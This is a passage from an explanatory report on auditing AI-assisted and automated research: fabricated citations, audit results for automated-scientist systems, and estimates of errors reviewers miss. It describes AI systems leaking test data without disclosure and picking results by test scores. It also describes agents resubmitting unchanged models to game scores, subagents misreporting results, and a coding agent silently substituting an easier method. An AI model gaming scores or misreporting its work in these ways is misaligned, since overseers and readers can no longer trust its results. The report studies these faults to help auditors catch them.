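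The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as the better estimate of the total if the background has not changed. Neither audit shows which AI models produced the references or proves that AI produced any particular one. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source.

### How many survive moderation and review

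Zhao and colleagues also measured how often fabricated citations survive when a paper is checked. Their two rates are for different archives and different checks. Topaz told ThePrint how many of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

| Check | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation at arXiv | 78.8% | Non-existent citations in submitted manuscripts that went on to appear on arXiv |
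| Journal editing and peer review | 85.3% | Non-existent citations in bioRxiv preprints that were still there in the journal version |
| Correction after publication | 98.4% | Papers flagged in the Lancet audit that nobody had corrected |

No group of papers in the study went through both checks, so the study did not measure what share of fabricated citations survives both. Multiplying the first two figures would give a rough estimate of 67%.

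The arXiv figure of 78.8% comes from a comparison with 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. Moderators don't check reference lists, so they mostly kept out the other 21.2% of fabricated references by rejecting manuscripts for other faults. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. If the 78.8% applies to the same period, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Papers with fabricated references are thus more likely than others to have other faults.

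For the journal figure, Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central. Together, editors, reviewers and authors removed 14.7% of the non-existent citations, so the reviewers' own detection rate must be lower. The sample contains only preprints that a journal published, so the figure excludes any manuscripts that journals rejected because of their references. Some unmatched references may also be real works missing from the indexes, which nobody had a reason to remove.

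The rate was clearly lower in the most prestigious tenth of journals in PubMed Central and clearly higher in the least prestigious tenth, but among the journals in between it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent link to prestige.

*HalluCitation Matters* compares submitted and published papers in computational linguistics. In the May 2025 reviewing round, 24.3% of the publicly available submissions contained at least one flagged reference, compared with 18.8% of the papers published at the conference that drew on that round. Review may have removed some of the affected papers, but the comparison is rough because most flagged references are false alarms and fewer than a fifth of the submissions were public.

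Reviewers miss these references partly because an affected paper usually has only one or two, as 91% did in the Lancet audit. The invented references also look familiar. When Zhao and colleagues could link the names in them to real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references. But reviewers also miss obvious cases. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) lists one from an accepted paper that gives the author's name as "Firstname Lastname", which suggests that nobody had read that paper's reference list.

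### From references to papers

Even when fewer than 1% of references are fabricated, a much larger share of papers can contain at least one, as with the arXiv preprints discussed earlier. The table assumes that each paper has 50 references and that fabricated references are distributed at random.

| Fabricated share of references | Papers with at least one | Papers with at least two |
|---|---|---|
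| 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.7% | 30% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found this pattern in papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and at USENIX Security. They used RefChecker, searched the web for references it could not match, and counted only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed, but in 2025 about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely fabrications. Some award-winning papers also contained likely fabrications.

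Fabricated references cluster, because an author who copies one from a chatbot without checking will probably copy others. If fabricated references were scattered randomly, one paper in 20 would correspond to the 0.7% row. But if exactly 5% of papers had two each and the rest had none, only 0.2% of references would be fabricated.

An audit of 17,842 computational linguistics papers found that the number with a confirmed fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Of those 275, 154 appeared at EMNLP 2025, where they made up 3.7% of the papers. These counts are minimums because the audit checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports that ACL, the field's main conference, ran its own check in 2026 and found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 already accepted papers.

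The most widely reported count comes from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. It scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and published a list of 100 fabricated citations. Ansari notes that the company's page mentions 51 affected papers in one place and lists 53 in another. Either figure is about 1.1% of the papers scanned. The citations were clustered, since 100 citations scattered at random would have affected about 99 papers, roughly twice as many.

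GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result. The company used the analysis to promote its new citation checker, according to The Decoder. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that ICLR has hired GPTZero to check submissions. But the company published each citation, so anyone can look them up. Its claim that the checker is more than 99% accurate deserves more doubt.

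For NeurIPS 2025, Russinovich and colleagues' figure implies about 265 papers with at least two fabrications, five times as many as GPTZero found with at least one. GPTZero says it found hundreds of fabricated citations but confirmed and listed only 100. Russinovich and colleagues call the fabrications they found "likely", and RefChecker's many false alarms in the small test are a reason for caution. The true share of affected papers is probably between the two figures.

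Checking references is cheap compared with reviewing papers. Russinovich and colleagues ran one scan for about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, scanning all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost roughly $210. Most of the total expense would be staff time spent sorting out false alarms.

### Whether a false reference invalidates a paper

Responding to GPTZero's report, the NeurIPS board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, the content of those papers was not necessarily invalid. For example, authors might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. Some hallucinated references still got through, although the board said it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations.

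Formatting seems to explain at most about a third of the 100 false citations GPTZero reported, since it should usually produce damaged versions of real references. Ansari classed 27 of the citations as mixtures of real and invented details, and another 4 had a working link to an unrelated paper. In 66 cases, nothing matched any real work. This is not conclusive, because one person did the sorting from GPTZero's notes, and a model given a vague description may replace a real work with an entirely invented one.

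Some authors may also have copied the false reference from elsewhere. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5% said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Ansari found one of the 100 in an early version of another paper. *HalluCitation Matters* reports that an invented paper on attacking language models has a Google Scholar entry and citations from other papers. *HalluCitation Matters* therefore opposes automatic penalties and prefers corrections.

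None of this shows whether the papers' results are wrong. The board's reply is logically correct, since citing a nonexistent paper in the introduction doesn't invalidate an experiment, but it is less convincing for work that uses other studies as its evidence. In the Lancet audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. In a 2025 review of surgical techniques, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues could check did not exist, and little of the review can remain without them.

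Jessica (2026) mocks the board's position in the title of a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*. A better objection is that a false reference may be a warning sign even when it is harmless in itself. The high rate of false references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected supports this, but accepted conference papers have already passed a stricter selection. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by hiding the reference lists and comparing how many errors experts find in the methods and results of accepted papers with false references and similar papers without them.

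In 2026, arXiv clarified that it may ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references, that they did not check AI-generated content. After the ban, they can post a paper on arXiv only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

### Real papers cited for what they do not say

None of these audits covers misrepresented sources. Zhao and colleagues believe these are more common than fabricated citations but give no rate, and no large audit of AI-assisted papers seems to have measured one. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) warns that unsupported citations can distort risk estimates and treatment recommendations in medicine.

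The closest thing to a baseline is the Lancet letter's statement, quoted by CIDRAP, that roughly one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. That figure doesn't separate wrong page numbers from misreported findings. But if only a tenth of those errors were misreported findings, they would affect 2.5% of references, about nine times the fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central.

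Baseline subtraction would work here too. Readers who don't know when each paper was published could check whether the cited sources support the claims in papers from before and after 2022. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of references that don't support the claim, they would need about 3,800 references from each period. At ten minutes per reference, that is nearly 1,300 hours of expert reading, which helps explain why researchers have counted titles instead.

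As search tools improve, the lack of data on how often papers misrepresent real sources could matter more. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that use retrieval. A checking program flagged seven, all of which were real works with errors in the reference details. The test was small and informal, but older studies of similar tools also found almost no invented references. As with legal research tools, though, retrieval doesn't prevent misrepresentation. If researchers move from ordinary chatbots to these tools, audits like those of Zhao and Topaz would find fewer fabricated citations even if misrepresented sources became more common.

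## Auditing research done by automated systems

A paper can have sound references and still describe an experiment that went wrong. When people do the research, a co-author has usually seen the code and remembers the failed attempts. An automated-scientist system carries a project from idea to written paper by itself, so there may be no such person. An auditor therefore needs the code and the logs of each step the system took to find out what happened.

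### The stages and their errors

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released one of the earliest automated research systems, the AI Scientist, in 2024. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates ideas, runs experiments, analyzes the results and writes a manuscript. The system also searches the literature and reviews its own papers.

| Stage | What the AI Scientist does | Error that can enter |
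|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposes experiments based on a goal and starting code from the user | The idea is trivial or impossible to test |
| Literature search | Looks for similar work in Semantic Scholar and labels the idea as new or not | A known idea passes as new |
| Experiment | Changes the starting code and runs it | The code has bugs or tests something else |
| Analysis | Calculates results and draws figures | The metric misleads, or only the best run counts |
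| Paper | Writes the text | Numbers differ from the logs, claims go too far, or references are fabricated |
| Self-review | Reads the text and recommends acceptance or rejection | Serious faults pass |

Errors at one stage affect later stages. If the literature search misses an earlier method, the experiment will probably leave out the most important comparison. The system's self-review is unlikely to detect the omission because it uses only the text of the finished paper.

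Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested this first version in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran it with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They asked it for ways to make recommender systems, which suggest films or products, use less energy, and supplied a working program, a small set of film ratings and two ideas of their own.

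The AI Scientist added ten ideas to the researchers' two and labelled all 12 as new, although several were well known. One of the researchers' ideas, e-fold cross-validation, already had papers under that name in the index the system searched.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven each led to a paper, and four of these papers contained wrong or invented numbers. At most three of the 12 ideas therefore produced a paper with correct numbers. Some of the experiments that ran were also unsound. In the e-fold experiment, the system planned to compare four settings but tested only one, and it never reran the standard method for comparison.

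The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Because it rejected almost everything, its verdicts were little help in judging quality. Each AI-written paper required about $6 in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work, so checking one properly could easily cost more than producing it.

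### Isolating four hidden faults

Missing sections and invented numbers are fairly easy to spot when the results are available. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist v2, for faults that leave a paper looking normal: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting a misleading metric, and running many experiments but reporting only the best one.

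Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts: a training set that the program learns from, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set that should be used only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues invented a task to prevent the systems from relying on memorized answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept it, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The systems had to develop programs that learned the rule from examples.

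Luo and colleagues tested whether seeing earlier methods' scores leads automated research systems to choose easier datasets. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and shuffled the list for every run. Each system had to choose four. In half of the runs, it also saw the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it saw the scores, compared with 18.0% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four names on the list whether or not it saw scores, which is arbitrary but doesn't favour easy datasets.

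**Leaked test data.** Luo and colleagues reversed the correct answers for 20% or 30% of the test items. A program that has learned the rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score means that the program has seen the altered answers or the system has changed the data. They found no training on test data in 20 runs of each system. But five runs of the AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit, three of them with a score of 100%, because the system had tested its program on part of the data or on new data it made itself. Its papers did not always disclose this.

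A score limit can't reveal every such problem. Agent Laboratory also invented its own data in one run, but that run scored only 66%, so the researchers needed the logs to discover it. Nine of its 20 runs scored below 60%, where guessing would score about 50%. A leak could have raised those scores substantially without bringing them to the limit.

**Misleading metrics.** Here the researchers needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but could disagree. The first was

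shape-weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and rᵢ is 1 if the program classified the row correctly and 0 if not. The second metric counted colours instead of shapes. Reversing the answers for some of the rows with the most shapes lowers the first metric more than the second, and a system that wanted to look good would then report only the second.

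Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 chose which metrics to report arbitrarily, but they didn't systematically choose those that made their results look better. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted metric whenever the instructions listed it first, even when it was the less favourable one. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the listed metrics in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

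Luo and colleagues tested whether a system uses test results to choose which experiment to continue with or report. For each of 20 projects, they gave the system five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and had it choose one. They then reversed only the test ranking and had it choose again. A system that ignored the test results would make the same choices both times.

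| Experiment chosen (200 trials each) | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data, original test results | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation data, test results reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data, original test results | 1.0% | 0% |
| Worst on training and validation data, test results reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

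Both systems used the test results to choose which method to report, which inflates the reported score. Suppose several methods are equally good, and each test score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of five scores is about 1.16σ too high, and the best of 150 is about 2.65σ too high. With 1,000 test items and a true accuracy of 70%, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. Reporting the best of five methods therefore adds about 1.7 points, and reporting the best of 150 adds about 3.8, even though every number in the paper is a real result.

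### What an auditor can find without the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an AI auditor could detect the four faults. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Leaked test data and misleading metrics were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted some by hand.

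| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Best result picked afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did barely better than guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time because half of the projects had the fault. Access to logs and code raised its detection rate from 47.0% to 78.3% and lowered its false alarm rate on sound projects from 44.3% to 30.0%.

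That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if faults were less common. If only 10% of projects had a given fault, the auditor with logs and code would flag about 35% of all projects, and fewer than a quarter of those would have the fault. About 3% of the projects it passed would still have the fault. If the auditor had only the paper, nearly 10% of the projects it passed would have the fault, about the same as with no audit.

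Luo and colleagues tested one AI model from 2025, Gemini, and no human auditors. An expert might notice more in a paper than Gemini did, but they still couldn't see a failed run that the paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require the logs and code of AI-generated research.

### Newer systems on open-ended questions

Better models have not removed the need for such checks. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts by their laboratory, Lossfunk, to have AI produce a machine-learning paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the text. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

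In one failed project, the coding agent was supposed to combine two particular methods, but it hit time limits after 1% of the training and switched to a simpler, standard method. The code might then have run perfectly while testing a different idea from the planned one. The models also rated experiments as successful when they had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the evaluating model reading the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs.

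Even the successful project depended on people, who helped select the idea, noticed faulty output the system had missed, and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. The success rate of one in four is very uncertain because it comes from only four projects, but the failures suggest what to look for in other systems' logs.

Acceptance at a conference is also weak evidence of quality. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. Decisions also vary between reviewers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

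Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who knew the questions well, graded the results. The agents could not have found the answers online.

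The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tried a handful of detection signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of this type could help. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

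Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never returned to them, and both spent less than half their money. Their own AI reviewers kept recommending rejection and often named the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

An auditor could have confirmed the numbers in both papers from the logs and code without finding the main problem, and would still have had to reject the papers' conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant manipulation of results, and the agents supplied code for reproducing them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agents that had delegated work to them caught all five errors before the final draft.

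This study is limited because it covers only two questions. The graders had also worked out their own answers beforehand and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent program and saw most of the same failures, so the choice of model and agent program probably doesn't explain them.

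### Checking a report statement by statement

Checking a paper's statements one by one shows how many are wrong, which a verdict on the whole paper doesn't. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kosmos* for the system of the same name, which analyses scientific data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours before writing reports. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one through their own analysis or literature search. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they could not copy its mistakes.

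| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

About 21 of the 102 statements were wrong, an average of seven per report. The percentages imply that only about 19 of the 102 were synthesis statements, 11 of them accurate. With so few statements, the true accuracy for that type could be between about 36% and 77%. Many of the researchers, including the two lead authors, work for Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos, and the team chose the reports itself.

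One of Kosmos's successes shows how synthesis can go wrong. The system analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and closely reproduced the findings of a study that was unpublished at the time. But it also tried to rule out one way the brain could have made these chemicals. That requires measurements over time, and the data showed only how much of each chemical was present. As in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the numbers were good but didn't fully support the conclusion.

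### Research with a score to aim at

Automated research has gone much better where a system could measure its own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each of ten faults, such as deception. For every fault, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

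The study's design prevents several of the faults that Luo and colleagues found. Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the results. An AI monitor compared this description with the code. The agents never saw the test examples. The final test used Petri, an audit program that had played no part in choosing the methods. Petri holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and its tests showed improvement on almost every behavioural fault.

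The researchers also used AI to check the logs of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the final check for cheating, so the check may have missed tricks that the model's own reasoning tends to justify, and the 2.4% would not include these.

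The comparison with human researchers gives the agents an advantage, because the agents' best score came from about 150 noisy attempts per fault, while the people had one attempt at each idea and no feedback. The researchers who ran the comparison acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The agents in this study and in the main experiments by Kirgis and colleagues all ran on Opus 4.8. The results are compatible, because an agent can use a benchmark to check whether its last idea worked but has no comparable way to check whether a research question has a convincing answer. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find a solution and wrongly believing you have found one. The two rejected papers were failures of the first kind, which is less dangerous, since everyone involved could see that the papers had not answered the question.

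### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, a formal proof can provide a clear standard even for open questions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

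By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The main remaining risk for these results is that the claim was mistranslated into Lean, as happened with some of the *Annals of Mathematics* theorems. The argument itself could also be wrong in the rest, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of them may contain errors.

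The first errors came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related ones. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts.

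These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only detected errors, and few people have had time to look for more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard examined 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

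Some manuscripts are also very hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Experts who can't follow a proof are unlikely to find its mistakes.

The number of problems OpenAI tried matters for the manuscripts without a Lean proof, whereas a valid Lean proof remains valid no matter how many other attempts failed. If the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the others, about 37 of the 387 apparent solutions, or nearly 10%, would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how a low rate of false proofs can lead to a much higher error rate in the published results. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders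 estimate the real rate.

OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave a Lean proof for each of its ten results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks that in October, too, the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. For its own test on open conjectures, Epoch AI accepts only a Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture.

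Lean can't show whether a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts an October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website that OpenAI's researchers relied on listed a problem as "open" if the site's owner knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. The first AI Scientist instead missed published work, but in both cases people could have mistaken known results for discoveries.

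### An audit in order

An auditor of automated research should ask for the code, the data and the raw logs of every run before starting. It also helps to have an experiment plan that the system could not change afterwards. The auditor should read the paper last, because a fluent account of the results can make it harder to notice what is missing.

1. **Rerun the code.** Use a clean computer and compare every number with the paper, which would have exposed the invented results in the first AI Scientist's papers. Check as well that the code carries out the planned experiment, since Lossfunk's agents sometimes replaced a difficult method with an easier one. If the results depend on chance, repeat them with several random starting points.
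2. **Inspect the discarded runs.** Count every attempt in the raw logs, and find out how the system chose the one it reported. If it used test results to choose, test the chosen method again on fresh data. Don't rely on the system's own summaries, which may describe a failed run as a success.
3. **Check the data split.** Look for items that appear in both the training and test sets, and confirm that the system used all of the intended test data. A perfect score on data with known errors is a strong sign that it used something else.
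4. **Recompute the metric.** Calculate it from the stored predictions with separate code, along with any other metric that the plan called for. Do the same for the method used as a comparison. One Lossfunk project went ahead although its comparison method performed 95% below its published level, so beating it would have meant nothing.
5. **Read the paper.** Ask whether the verified results support the conclusions, and search for earlier work under other names. This step needs an expert in the subject, because it is where both of the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed and where Kosmos made the largest share of errors.

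## Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

An expert who reads a paper after checking its code and logs will still miss some errors. Estimating how many requires knowing the detection rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers find. Researchers can measure this rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find, or by having two people check the same work separately and comparing their lists. Both methods usually underestimate the number of missed errors, and can do so severely when AI systems do the checking.

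### Planting errors on purpose

Suppose a team plants 40 errors in its code and the reviewers, who don't know which errors are planted, report 24 of them. Their detection rate is 24/40, or 60%. They also report 18 real errors. If they find real errors at the same rate, then

real errors present = 18 / 0.60 = 30

and they missed 12. The team keeps a list of the planted errors so that it can remove them afterwards.

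With only 40 planted errors, the estimate of the detection rate is imprecise. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, so reviewers may have missed between about 6 and 22 errors.

A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors but only 18 of 60 real ones (30%), the estimate will be that they missed 12 real errors, when they actually missed 42. Planting more errors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

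Planted errors can be too easy to find because people tend to think of well-known mistakes, or because planting an error can leave traces. Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs, including one in a function with a leftover line that loaded an unused date tool. Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, found that bug in all five attempts, but in only two of five after Zietsman removed the line.

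It is better to plant mistakes that earlier reviewers missed and that were found later, though even these are probably easier to catch than errors nobody has ever found. The team should also mix them into ordinary work, since reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

### Comparing two independent reviewers

The second method needs no planted errors. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors and reviewer B finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. B therefore found half of A's errors. If B also found half of all the errors, there are 30:

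total errors = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, together they have found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10). The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the errors. That puts the total at about 30, of which both reviewers missed about 5. Ecologists use the same calculation, known as capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

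The estimate depends heavily on how much the lists overlap. If A and B had 12 errors in common, it would be 2 missed errors, and if they had 8, it would be more than 10.

The formula also requires that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. This condition fails when some errors are hard for everyone to find. In the table below, the code contains 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and A and B work independently.

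| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by A | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by B | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Found by both, on average | 9.6 | 0.6 | 10.2 |

A and B submit almost the same lists as before, so the formula again estimates that there are about 30 errors. But there are actually 40, and the reviewers missed 15 instead of 5. Errors that neither reviewer could recognise would not affect the lists.

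The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on documentation and the other on logic, their lists will overlap little even if together they miss almost nothing. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because usually only one reviewer reports them. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before counting it. This is difficult where experts disagree, as METR's maintainers did about human patches that projects had already merged.

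### How much reviewers found without AI

According to *The Peer Review Process*, the medical researchers Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five.

Schroter and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2008. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers received reports of randomized trials containing nine planted errors that the researchers considered major, and found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* adds that there were three such papers, each read by at least 418 reviewers, and that the average ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. Reviewers therefore found only 29% to 33% of the planted errors.

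Reviewers can also miss a fault in the main conclusion. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* mentions a study in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that a fictitious manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* says that in several experiments with planted errors, no reviewer found all the errors and some found none.

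Reviewers may do even worse with flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. That is consistent with planted errors being easier to find, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a missing detail in a report is a different kind of fault from a major error.

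Journals usually have more than one reviewer read a paper. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for all three to find. Adding reviewers also doesn't help catch errors that none of them checks for, which may be why about 85% of the fabricated citations in bioRxiv preprints survived journal review.

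*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline for code. In the study, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted faults. The faults did not include bugs that crash the program, which an author would normally notice before asking for a review. Developers working without AI found a median of 50% of the faults.

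Most of these faults made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it behave incorrectly, so the detection rate for functional bugs may differ from 50%. The programs had at most 528 lines and required no special knowledge. Reviewers may well find a smaller share of faults in a large project, where they have to understand code outside the change.

### How an AI-written review affects the reviewer

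The same experiment tested whether developers find more faults when they start from an AI-written review. In 24 reviews they had no help, in 24 they received comments from GPT-4, and in 24 they received a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers had compiled but presented as AI output.

GPT-4's review comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these comments found a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as developers working alone. They reported more faults in total (11.8 per review, compared with 7.7), but the additional faults were minor. Even developers given a complete list of the planted faults saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

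GPT-4 missed 58% of the faults. If developers who read its comments had then searched as successfully as developers did alone, they would have found half of those missed faults, for a total of about 71%. Some of the missed faults may have been hard for both GPT-4 and the developers, but developers with GPT-4's comments also searched less widely. They commented on 371 different lines, mostly near the places GPT-4 had pointed out, while those without AI commented on 484.

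This looks like automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Developers seem to have assumed that the parts GPT-4 hadn't mentioned needed less attention. They also kept 89% of its findings, but many of those were correct, so this alone is not evidence of bias. Measuring how readily developers accept false comments would require planting some in the AI's review.

The experiment was too small to rule out that GPT-4's comments halved or doubled the odds of finding a given fault. A developer who finds 50% of faults alone might therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the comments. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models of 2026. Developers who received the complete list of planted faults usually reported all of them, so a better AI review should raise the total found even if developers add little to it. In that case, the final detection rate would depend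 almost entirely on the AI.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the developer has submitted a review. This would also keep the two lists separate, as the two-reviewer estimate requires, but developers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports an experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which developers generally preferred a tool that showed the AI's review at the start, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code.

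These figures should not be applied to other kinds of checking. Security reviewers look for flaws that ordinary use never triggers. Readers of AI-written papers may lack the logs and code, which raised an AI auditor's detection rate from 47% to 78% in the study by Luo and colleagues. To estimate how many errors such reviewers miss, an organisation that depends on them would have to test them on planted errors of the relevant kind.

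### Whether reviewers become less careful over time

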